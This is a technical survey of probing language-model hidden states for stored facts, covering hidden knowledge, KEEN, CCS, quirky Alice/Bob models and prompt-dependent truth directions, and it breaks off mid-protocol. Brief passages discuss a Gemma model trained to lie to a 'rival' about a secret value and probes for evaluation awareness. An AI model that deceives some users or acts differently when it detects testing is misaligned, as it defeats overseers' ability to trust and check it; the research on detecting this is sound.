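These models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a name can't depend on later words. If a prompt begins "Brad Pitt" and enrichment supplies the co-star, the hidden state at the name contains the co-star before the model processes the question. If recall supplies the co-star, the hidden state at the name identifies the actor but doesn't contain the co-star, which the model retrieves only at the end of the prompt, when it produces the answer. Some facts may involve both, with part of the evidence for an answer added at the name and the rest at the end.

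If "present before the question" refers to hidden states, it can therefore be true of one stored fact and false of another, even though the weights hold both before the prompt arrives. A probe that reads the hidden state at a subject's name could find the first fact and miss the second, so a miss would not show that the model had failed to store the fact. Word order also affects what the probe finds. In "Who starred in a movie alongside Brad Pitt?", the model processes most of the question before the name, so even a fact that is present at the name may be there because of the question.

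## What hidden states reveal beyond the model's answers

When a model answers a question wrongly, its hidden states may still contain information about the right answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on hidden states to test whether models store facts that their output probabilities don't show. They call this *hidden knowledge*, and say that earlier studies had hinted at it but had not defined it.

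### Ranking every answer

Most tests score the one answer a model gives. Gekhman and colleagues instead measure how well information from the model can rank many answers to the same question. They pair each correct answer with each wrong one and calculate

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, and a random ranking gets about half of them right. The full definition averages K over every wording of the question. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if K is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. A single wrong answer that scores too high, under any wording, makes K* 0.

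K depends on how the answers are scored. *External* scores use only the model's token probabilities, while *internal* scores can also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

The researchers tried three external scores:

- the probability that the model produces the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens;
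- the same probability averaged per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage;
- P(True), for which they show the model the question with a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability of "correct".

Their internal score is the probe's estimate that an answer is correct.

### The Volvo B58

One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The table gives the scores of six answers for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

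| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Probability per token | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

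Plain probability ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", but it ranks "Volvo Buses" above none of them, so it orders three of the eight pairs correctly. Averaging per token moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", which reduces the total to two. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two, for a total of five, because the tie between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" doesn't count. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly.

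K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe's highest score was 0.465, so a yes-or-no test with a cut-off of 0.5 would have rejected all six answers, including both correct ones.

The example is weaker evidence of a stored fact than it looks, because the question contains the word "Volvo". The researchers removed questions that contained the reference answer, but this one passed the filter because its reference answer is "Volvo Buses". They argue that the model still has to identify "B58" as the bus and not the engine. But a probe could also rank these answers correctly by giving higher scores to those that repeat a word from the product's name. It could have learned to do this from the 500 other questions about manufacturers, and the word-counting classifier that Zhong and colleagues trained on LAMA did very well on manufacturers in much the same way. This method is less useful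 for the other relations in the study.

### A thousand answers to each question

The test set has about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these because each question has one specific answer that is hard to guess, unlike questions about professions or capitals. They tested versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B trained to follow instructions.

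Each model answered each question once by taking the most probable token at every step, and 1,000 more times with random sampling. For 64% of the questions, the reference answer was not among the results, so the researchers added it. Another language model judged which answers were correct. After checking 1,080 of its judgments by hand, the researchers estimated that between 91% and 100% of the answers it accepted were right, depending on the relation.

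The probe reads the hidden state that the model computes from a question and a candidate answer. It was trained on 2,000 other questions, 500 for each relation, after any that overlapped with the test facts were removed. It therefore can't have learned a test fact, such as who wrote a particular book, from its training examples.

The probe had a higher average K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The relative gap averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama.

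These percentages don't show how many more facts the hidden states contain. P(True) was the best external score every time, so the gap is large when a model is poor at judging proposed answers. For example, if the probe had a K of 0.80 on two models, the gap would be 14% for a model with a P(True) score of 0.70 and 57% for one with a score of 0.51. The model with the larger gap also benefited less in practice. When the researchers used the probe to pick one of the sampled answers, Llama's accuracy rose from 22.1% to 25.4%, and Gemma's only from 22.7% to 23.7%.

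The probe sometimes identified correct answers that the model never gave. In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once. Gekhman and colleagues also counted cases under stricter conditions, requiring that no correct answer appeared in any wording, that the reference answer had a probability below 1%, and that K* was 1. These cases made up 7.2% of the questions, or about 13% of those the model never answered correctly. Random ranking would put the right answer above 50 wrong ones 2% of the time.

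### Recognition and production

A hidden state depends on the prompt as much as on the weights, so a probe that reads it does not bypass the prompt. In this test, the prompt includes the correct answer but does not mark it as correct, and the test presents wrong answers in the same way. To rank the answers, the probe needs other information, which could come from the model's weights, a clue in the wording, or a general pattern in the probe's training examples. If we can exclude the last two, the result shows that the weights help the model *recognise* the answer, but not that they enable the model to *produce* it.

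A model could recognise the answer through a link that doesn't help it produce the answer, as in the multiple-choice tests of the reversal curse. If it had learned only to go from Volvo Buses to the company's products, it could recall the B58 once the prompt named the company. Gekhman and colleagues compare the gap to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, and to the distinction psycholinguists draw between comprehension and production.

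The probability of producing an answer comes from the model's predictions before each token of the answer, while the probe uses a hidden state from after the whole answer. Comparing the two mixes the difference between hidden states and outputs with the difference between recognising an answer and producing one. P(True) is a fairer comparison for the probe, because the model has also read the proposed answer by that point. The 40% figure uses the best external score, so it compares recognition with recognition.

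A model may fail to generate an answer that it would still rate as correct. Gemma never gave "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the answer tied for first place when ranked by P(True), so the model's outputs still contained strong evidence for it.

### Uncertainty and plausibility

A probe may detect whether a model is unsure rather than whether a particular answer is right. Since models make more mistakes when they are unsure, such a probe would sort right answers from wrong ones well across many questions. Gekhman and colleagues reply that K compares answers to the same question, so uncertainty that lowers every candidate's score equally would not change their order.

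In many earlier studies, the right answers came mostly from questions the model knew and the wrong ones from questions it didn't, so a probe could succeed by telling the two kinds of question apart. To try to prevent this, *Inside-Out* used only questions the model answered correctly, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one to the same question. The paper did not test whether the usual method would have caused a problem in its own setting.

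This answers the worry about uncertainty well, but a probe could also prefer answers that look right regardless of the question. The wrong candidates were usually plausible because they were the model's own samples, but the right and wrong training examples differed in style. The right ones were the model's most probable answers and matched the database's wording exactly. The wrong ones came from very random sampling, which tends to produce odder text. The probe might therefore have learned to favour names that look like database entries, and the reference answers that the researchers added to the test also have that style.

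One way to check is to train a probe on the answers without the questions and see how well it ranks the answers. *Inside-Out* does not include this control, but *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) includes a similar one on logic problems, where models judged whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. The paper measures success by AUC, the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5. K applies the same idea within a single question.

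For the small model Qwen3-0.6B, a probe scored 0.962 with the premises and 0.817 without them, so much of its success came from the conclusions alone. For instance, a negated sentence was often recognisable as the invalid one. When the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles exchanged, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. These results show that the control can make a large difference, but they don't measure how much *Inside-Out*'s findings depend on plausibility, because the conclusions tested here are not facts that a model could have stored.

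*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A score computed from hidden states beat the models' outputs in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. A version that used only the answer kept 96% of the accuracy. The researchers take this as a sign that most of the advantage came from how true the answer's text seemed by itself. That may reflect stored facts as well as style, but the score hardly depended on the question.

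Testing the model on facts it can't have stored would cover all these explanations at once. It would show how high K goes when only clues and patterns are available. That baseline could be well above chance, since Villuri and colleagues measured 0.817 without the premises.

### One wording and three external scores

The definition of K averages over all wordings of a question, but the researchers used only one wording of each. They explain that they already had to sample, judge and score 1,000 answers per question. "Perfect" knowledge in this study therefore means a perfect ranking for one wording. The claim that a model never produces an answer is also limited to one prompt. Sampling the same prompt a thousand times is no substitute for trying a few different wordings, as BERT's answers about DirectX showed.

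A harder problem is that an internal score must beat every external score to show hidden knowledge, and no experiment can try them all. Gekhman and colleagues correctly point out that one such internal score is enough, so they did not need to find the best probe. But a better external score would narrow the gap between the internal and external results. The comparison was also uneven, because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions, whereas the external scores had no training for the task.

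Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what people call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic problems, although the correct answer to half was "no". But its score for "yes" was usually higher when the conclusion was valid. The difference between its "yes" and "no" scores had an AUC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in AUC shrank to 0.008.

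This explanation doesn't carry over directly to *Inside-Out*. K depends only on the order of the answers, so a badly placed cut-off can't lower it. P(True) already compares the model's scores for "correct" and "incorrect", so it ranks answers by the same kind of difference that Villuri and colleagues recommend. The labels could still matter, though. To calculate P(True), *Inside-Out* had the model reply with "A" for correct or "B" for incorrect. When Villuri and colleagues used letters instead of words, with "B" for a valid conclusion, the AUC of a 4-billion-parameter model fell as low as 0.03, meaning it ranked almost everything backwards. The letters in *Inside-Out* are assigned more naturally, but P(True) might have done better with words.

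Armstrong and colleagues show more directly how much the choice of external score matters. On three sets of multiple-choice knowledge questions, they compared an internal score with two kinds of external score: the probability of the answer's text and the model's choice among lettered options. The internal score beat the text probability in 34 of 36 combinations of model and question set, but it lost to the best lettered score in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. So the same hidden states seem to contain more knowledge than the outputs or less, depending on how the researcher scores the outputs.

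That result doesn't refute *Inside-Out*, whose questions were harder to guess and whose probe had more training. Armstrong and colleagues calculated their internal score from only 50 labelled questions, although the outputs still led by 8.2 to 12.8 points when they used 200. Hidden states may also add information to the outputs without outperforming them. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to a combination of several output scores raised AUC slightly on multiple-choice questions, by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. The gain was less than 0.005 on a second task, where the outputs were already close to perfect.

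### Whether a better prompt would do the same

Calderon and colleagues, including Gekhman, suggest another reading of hidden knowledge. A fact that seems accessible only through a model's hidden states may be one the model can recall in some contexts but not others, so the right prompt would bring it out.

The later experiments in *Thinking to Recall* support this, because reasoning helped models give correct answers that they practically could not give without it. The weaker models gained most, which Gekhman and colleagues interpret as a sign that these models have more hidden knowledge. But the experiments used Gemini models and Qwen3-32B, so we don't know whether reasoning would recover the answers that the probe found in Llama, Mistral and Gemma. Some changes to the prompt also help only a little. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) added "think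 step-by-step" to closed-book questions, which raised the recall of GPT-OSS-20B, a model already trained to reason, by 1.1 and 1.3 points on two benchmarks.

Both readings place the fact in the weights, but they differ on whether the model's outputs could ever show it. A successful prompt would be better evidence of storage than a successful probe. If Gemma answers "Volvo Buses" to a new wording that doesn't give the answer away, we don't have to account for what a trained classifier contributed. The obvious next experiment is to reword the 7.2% of questions with perfect rankings and no correct samples. Any correct answers that then appear were stored but hard to recall. For the rest, it would still be unclear whether the probe had found a stored fact or made a good guess.

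### Probes that see only the question

A probe can also be applied to the hidden state before any answer appears. With no candidate answer to assess, it predicts only whether the model will answer correctly. Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained such probes on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions, and predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. Models that sometimes replied "I don't know" tended to do so when the probe's score was low.

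Such a probe could succeed by recognising hard questions rather than by detecting what this particular model has stored. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting one model's success from another model's hidden states. On complete sets of factual questions, the other model's hidden states worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models tested. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of these questions, so whatever predicted one model's success usually predicted the others' too.

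The researchers then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. On these questions, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% for all three models on all three factual datasets. The advantage grew from the early and middle layers onwards, as we would expect if those layers were retrieving stored facts. It did not appear in mathematics. So a question-only probe mostly detects how difficult the question is, along with a modest signal about what the individual model can recall.

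### How much a model knows about a name

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) use a probe called KEEN to estimate what share of questions about a subject a model would answer correctly, without asking it those questions. The probe's only input is the model's hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, when the name follows the words "This document describes".

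They chose 3,472 subjects from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, and wrote an average of 5.3 questions about each by filling templates with facts from Wikidata. For George Washington, the open model Pythia 12B answered two-thirds of 12 questions correctly, so the target for the probe was 0.67. KEEN averages the hidden states from three layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network, into a vector z and calculates

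estimated accuracy = σ(θ·z),

where θ is a list of weights learned by the probe and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on 65% of the subjects, used 15% for development and tested it on the remaining 20%.

Across six models, KEEN's estimates had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the models' actual accuracy, so they accounted for about a third to just under half of the variation between subjects. A subject's popularity, measured by visits to its Wikipedia page, had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32. KEEN also predicted how much of a biography written by the model would be true, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. For one model, Vicuna 13B, popularity on a logarithmic scale predicted this almost as well, with a correlation of 0.65 compared with KEEN's 0.66.

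Part of KEEN's success may come from detecting what kind of thing a name refers to. The researchers trained a version of KEEN on the words that the hidden state makes more likely, which Geva and colleagues had also examined for "Iron Man". Words such as "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" raised the estimate, while fragments of words and numbers often lowered it. Models may well have stored more facts about senators and films than about other subjects. But questions about a senator can also be easier to guess, and KEEN was trained on the number of correct answers, including guesses.

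An experiment that changed the weights gives better evidence. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, for 20 subjects, and reapplied the original KEEN probe. On average, the model's accuracy on the subject rose by 0.16 and KEEN's estimate rose by 0.18. The subject's name and the sentence around it did not change, so the estimate must have risen because of the new weights.

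Accuracy on other subjects fell after fine-tuning, while their KEEN scores hardly changed. The researchers selected 85 subjects with a clear mismatch, for which average accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 but KEEN's estimate had risen from 0.46 to 0.49. They copied the hidden states at the subject's name from a middle layer to the second-to-last layer, skipping the layers between. Accuracy rose by 0.24, almost back to its original level. At least for these selected subjects, fine-tuning had left the information in place, but the later layers had stopped the model from using it.

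KEEN is trained to predict a model's average accuracy on questions about a subject. It gives one score for each name but doesn't identify which questions the model can answer. If a model can answer six out of ten questions about Napoleon, the right estimate is 0.6, whichever six they are. As Gottesman and Geva acknowledge, the score doesn't show whether the model can name the military academy Napoleon attended. The hidden state at his name may well contain that information, but extracting it would require a probe trained to identify academies.

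## Whether a probe's reading belongs to the model or to the prompt

Gottesman and Geva's probe always read a name after the words "This document describes", and a different sentence might have changed the reading. The same uncertainty applies to probes for distinguishing true statements from false ones.

Most of these probes are linear. They multiply each number in a hidden state h by a learned weight and add up the results to get a score, s = w·h. The weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and s measures how far h lies along it. If true statements score high and false ones low, researchers often call w a truth direction.

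To show that the model holds these truths whatever it is asked, the direction must separate the same statements under other prompts. It must also respond to their truth rather than to something that happened to accompany truth in the test. One reason for doubt is that the truth probes Slocum and colleagues trained usually classified a false claim as true, whether it came from the weights or only from the prompt.

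### Finding truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true, because they wanted a method that would still work when people can't check the answers. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It takes the hidden state for each text and subtracts the average state for texts with the same ending, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

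The probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training makes the following loss as small as possible, on average over all the questions:

loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is 0 only when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small only when one of them is close to 0, so it penalises a probe that gives both statements a probability near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A probe that labels every true statement false has the same loss as one that labels them all correctly, so Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on the test set.

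Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards "yes" or "no", were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also varied about half as much as the models' answers when the wording changed. In one test, starting the prompt with several wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of the question-answering model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%.

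That result may not show that knowledge survives a misleading prompt. Burns and colleagues note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the prefix may have disrupted UnifiedQA's answers without causing it to imitate mistakes. CCS was also robust only when applied to the part of the network that processes the input. Its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5% when it was applied to the part that generates the answer.

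Most of the datasets provide little evidence about stored facts, because the prompt supplied the material for the answer, such as a film review to classify as positive or negative. CCS also requires the model to evaluate whether a text is true as it reads it, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear when models do this.

### What else satisfies the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. It could instead track any property that divides questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. The probe could set p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for all the others. The two probabilities would always add up to 1 and one of them would always be 0, so the loss would be exactly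 zero.

The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training will find them. To test that, the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. With the language model Chinchilla, the accuracy of CCS at classifying the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of its training runs sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Two standard methods that do not use the consistency requirement, principal component analysis and clustering, also detected the added word.

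A more realistic distraction had the same effect. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, Alice answered correctly on every topic except companies, where she answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted her wrong answers about companies, although she had not yet commented on the text being classified.

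Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods find whichever feature is most prominent in the hidden states, and the prompt partly determines which feature that is. The hidden states still contained the truth, since probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, but nothing in the unsupervised methods favored it over other features.

Newer methods have not solved the problem. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several on politicians' statements. When used to sort the statements by factual accuracy, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. None worked reliably on any of the study's three challenges.

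### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

The best evidence that a probe can detect truth independently of the prompt comes from models trained to make mistakes when the prompt contains a particular name. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 fine-tuned models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". One dataset asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, and Bob's rule is to say yes if the city lies east of Greenwich. For Sydney, the model should say "No" for Alice and "Yes" for Bob.

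The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the true answer and the model's answer were the same. A probe could succeed there by following either one. They then applied it to Bob's prompts, where the two often differed. They measured success by AUC and calculated

share recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUC of a probe that had learned Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained and tested on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, and the best probe reached 0.79, recovering about three-quarters of the gap.

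As a baseline, Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random directions and used Alice's easy questions only to decide which end of each direction meant "true". Directions that separated Bob's true and false examples reasonably well were fairly common. A probe's good score therefore doesn't show that training the probe has found the one place where the model represents truth.

The result also depended on the layer. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. The researchers used only Alice's prompts to choose the earliest layer where the probe did nearly as well as it did on its best layer. Someone who used the last layer could have reached a different conclusion about the same model.

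Only some of the datasets concern stored facts; the others include arithmetic, the sentiment of reviews, and questions with a supporting passage. On capitals and book authors, fine-tuning barely taught the models Bob's mistakes, so the floor and ceiling were almost equal (0.89 and 0.93 for capitals, 0.64 and 0.64 for authors) and the share of the gap recovered meant little. The hemisphere questions worked much better. On the hard ones, the method that did best overall recovered 92% of the gap, though a city's name often hints at its location.

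Changing "Alice" to "Bob" is also a small change to a prompt, and the probes worked better with a new name than with new wording. When Mallen and colleagues trained and tested Mistral 7B with a mixture of at least ten templates, the average share recovered fell from 63% to 41%, and for CCS it fell from 67% to about zero. Ending every template with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" raised the average to 61%.

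*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe trained only on honest answers can badly mislead. A Gemma model had learned through rewards to report a secret value, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained on ally prompts had an AUC of 0.006 on rival prompts, so it ranked nearly everything backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The true value could still be read from those states, although the first probe's failure made it look as though the model had stopped representing it. Because the prompt states the value, the experiment is about how to interpret probes and does not test whether the model stores a fact in its weights.

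### Facts that change sides in a conversation

Longer prompts can reverse a probe's output even when the probe was trained on both true and false answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B yes-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They paired each question with "Yes" and then with "No", and trained a probe to tell from the hidden state at that word whether the answer was factual.

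The researchers told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question wrongly. After a few examples, the probe ranked false answers to general science questions above true ones. It had evidently learned to recognise the answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers then trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to rely on a feature that separated true from false answers in both.

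They tested the new probe during longer conversations, including one in which the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. They measured the margin, which is the probe's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong answer, summed over all the questions. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions. It became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, meaning that the probe rated the false answers as more factual overall.

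The model's own answers changed in much the same way. Its accuracy on questions related to chakras fell from 77.8% with an empty prompt to 0% after the conversation, while its accuracy on general science fell only from 99% to 95%. The weights didn't change, so they still contained whatever had enabled the model to answer 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly. A negative reading therefore doesn't show that a fact is missing from the weights.

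Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the probe's readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. The readings moved much less after the model had told a clearly fictional story. Replaying a script from another model had a similar effect.

The conversation about chakras gave the model no reason to answer science questions differently, so the stable readings on science facts don't necessarily mean that the model holds those facts more firmly. The opposite-day instruction covered every question, and under it the original probe's readings reversed for science too.

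The study used only a few conversations, and a smaller Gemma model with 4 billion parameters showed little change. Some questions about consciousness also have no agreed answer, so the chakra conversation is the clearer case. Even so, a probe that had passed the opposite-day test failed in a context it had not been trained on. This failure is compatible with Mallen and colleagues' results, because their probes had to work for a different name in an otherwise familiar prompt.

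### What control tasks rule out

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Suppose a probe labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, the researchers give each word a random label that stays the same wherever it appears, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective. The hidden states can't contain these labels, because someone has just made them up. Any success must come from the probe learning them word by word. The difference between the two scores is called *selectivity*:

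selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A large difference is evidence that the probe does more than memorise. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks at labelling parts of speech, but more selective.

A small difference between a probe's scores on the real task and the control task is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one, although another test suggested that it relied less on memorising than other methods did. Hidden states usually preserve which word the model has just read, and a probe needs nothing else to learn the control task's random label for each word.

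For factual probes, the random labels have to follow a feature that recurs across statements. If every statement gets its own random label and the test uses new statements, no probe can beat 50%, so the control is uninformative. Giving all statements about France one random label and all those about Italy another would show how much a probe could gain by recognising the country. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this approach to hidden states from a chain of reasoning, where the recurring feature is a state's position in the chain. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which tests whether the probe can do more than recognise the position.

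Control tasks measure what the added training can achieve by itself, as did the networks with random weights that researchers used to check tuned prompts. They can't show which property of the hidden states a probe has found. A highly selective probe might respond to whether a statement is true, how plausible it sounds, or which answer the prompt calls for. Control tasks also don't show whether the reading would hold under a new prompt, or whether the model uses the information.

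### Thirty-six wordings of one contrast

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a probe's reading of evaluation awareness depends on wording. Evaluation awareness means that a model represents that someone is testing it. To look for it, researchers usually take the average hidden state for prompts that announce a test and subtract the average for prompts that describe ordinary use. The difference is the probe direction, which is scored by how well it separates new examples of the two kinds.

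This method does not specify how to announce a test. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, paired them in all 36 ways, and put the same tasks in each pair. For the same model, two directions built from the same pair of wordings but separate halves of the tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Directions built from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

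Noël then compared the scores of four sizes of the same model, Qwen2.5. The choice of model alone accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Much more came from how each model responded to each wording. When the description of a test was held fixed, changing only the description of ordinary use moved the correlation between score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether evaluation awareness rises or falls with model size, and both results lay within the range Noël produced by changing the wording.

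The ranking of the models changes with the wording, so testing more examples can't make it reliable. Averaging over more wordings helps, and Noël estimates that a reliable ranking would take about nine if the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

One of the earlier studies had built its directions from pairs of prompts, averaging the difference between the two hidden states in each pair. As another check, Noël repeated this procedure but randomly flipped the signs of the differences before averaging, which made the directions meaningless. They still reached 70–116% of the published scores. One reason is that the score comes from whichever layer gives the best result, and with many layers to choose from, one can score well by chance. Another is that the two kinds of test example differ in wording. A classifier that only counted words told them apart with an AUC of 0.993.

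The 0.8% figure describes differences between four closely related models. If all four were equally aware of being tested, even a perfect probe's readings would vary little between them. Two other series of models gave different figures, though the model's share of the variance was small in both. The wordings may also have something in common, because their directions had a cosine of 0.37, while two random directions in a space with so many dimensions would have a cosine close to zero. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all the wordings.

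### From evaluation awareness to facts

Noël points out that researchers build truth directions in the same way, by subtracting one average from another under a prompt they choose. Two of the checks therefore apply directly, so researchers need to test a factual probe under many wordings and compare its score with that of a content-free direction.

The wording effect in Noël's experiment may not be the same size in a factual probe. The wording created the contrast between Noël's two groups, whereas a factual probe can use the same wording around true and false statements. Subtracting one average from the other then cancels anything the wording adds equally to both, leaving only effects that differ between true and false statements.

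Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, compared truth directions in Llama 3.1 8B using facts about which country a city is in. The direction for plain statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", was almost at right angles to the direction for the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". When the prompt used different wording to ask the model to judge the statements, the direction was very similar to the one for the original question.

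Much of that change may come from where the probe reads. When the researchers kept the opening question but removed "Answer:", the direction was again close to the one for plain statements. The probe was then reading the end of the statement instead of a later point where the model was about to answer.

The study also shows how a probe can score almost perfectly without detecting truth. A probe on layer 4 separated true from false statements nearly without error, but ranked negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", almost exactly backwards. By the middle layers, the probe handled negation well. Poulis and colleagues attribute the layer 4 error to surface features. A probe that responded to whether a city and a country belong together would make the same mistake. That link would have to come from the weights, so such a probe could detect truth poorly and still read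 a stored fact.

Other results also depend on how the prompt is changed. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained lie detectors on a model's reply to a follow-up question, and three versions of the question gave median accuracies of 0.82, 0.79 and 0.79. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, made larger changes, including translating questions and adding context. Their average score for Qwen2.5-7B implies that the hidden state for a fact moved about 1.5 times the typical distance between the states for two different facts of the same kind, even after they corrected for shifts common to all the facts. Among questions that the model first answered correctly, 83.8% of those whose hidden states moved less stayed correct, compared with 66.3% of those whose states moved more.

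Such a large movement may not change a probe's reading, because a probe measures only one direction and is unaffected by movement at right angles to it. None of these studies measured how much of the reading depends on whether the weights hold the fact and how much depends on the wording, which is what matters most for storage. Measuring this requires testing a set of wordings on both models that have learned the facts and models that have not.

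### A protocol for factual probes

The ideal design for comparing models would suit this test. Model A is trained on text saying that Anya Forger was born in Princeton, and model B on text saying that she was born in Chicago. The experimenter uses the probe to score both statements in each model, and repeats this for many invented people.

1. **Hold the facts out.** Train the probe on real facts, using the model from which A and B both started, and keep birthplaces out of its training altogether. *Inside-Out* didn't go this far, because it trained and tested its probe on the same relations. Then freeze the probe. Jayabahu trained a new probe for each of several prompts, and on one of them it had an AUC of 0.080, while a frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same examples. A difference between models could arise in the same way if each had its own probe. The frozen probe must also still work on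 ordinary facts in both A and B, in case their later training has moved the hidden states.

2. **Vary the wording.** Include plain statements, questions, longer conversations and prompts that call for a false answer. Use some of them to train the probe and others only to test it. Noël's estimate of nine wordings is a reasonable starting point, although it concerns a different concept and the ranking of models. Report the result for each wording, because an average could hide one that reverses the reading.

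3. **Compare with a model that never learned the fact.** If s is the probe's score, calculate

   [s_A(Princeton) − s_A(Chicago)] − [s_B(Princeton) − s_B(Chicago)].

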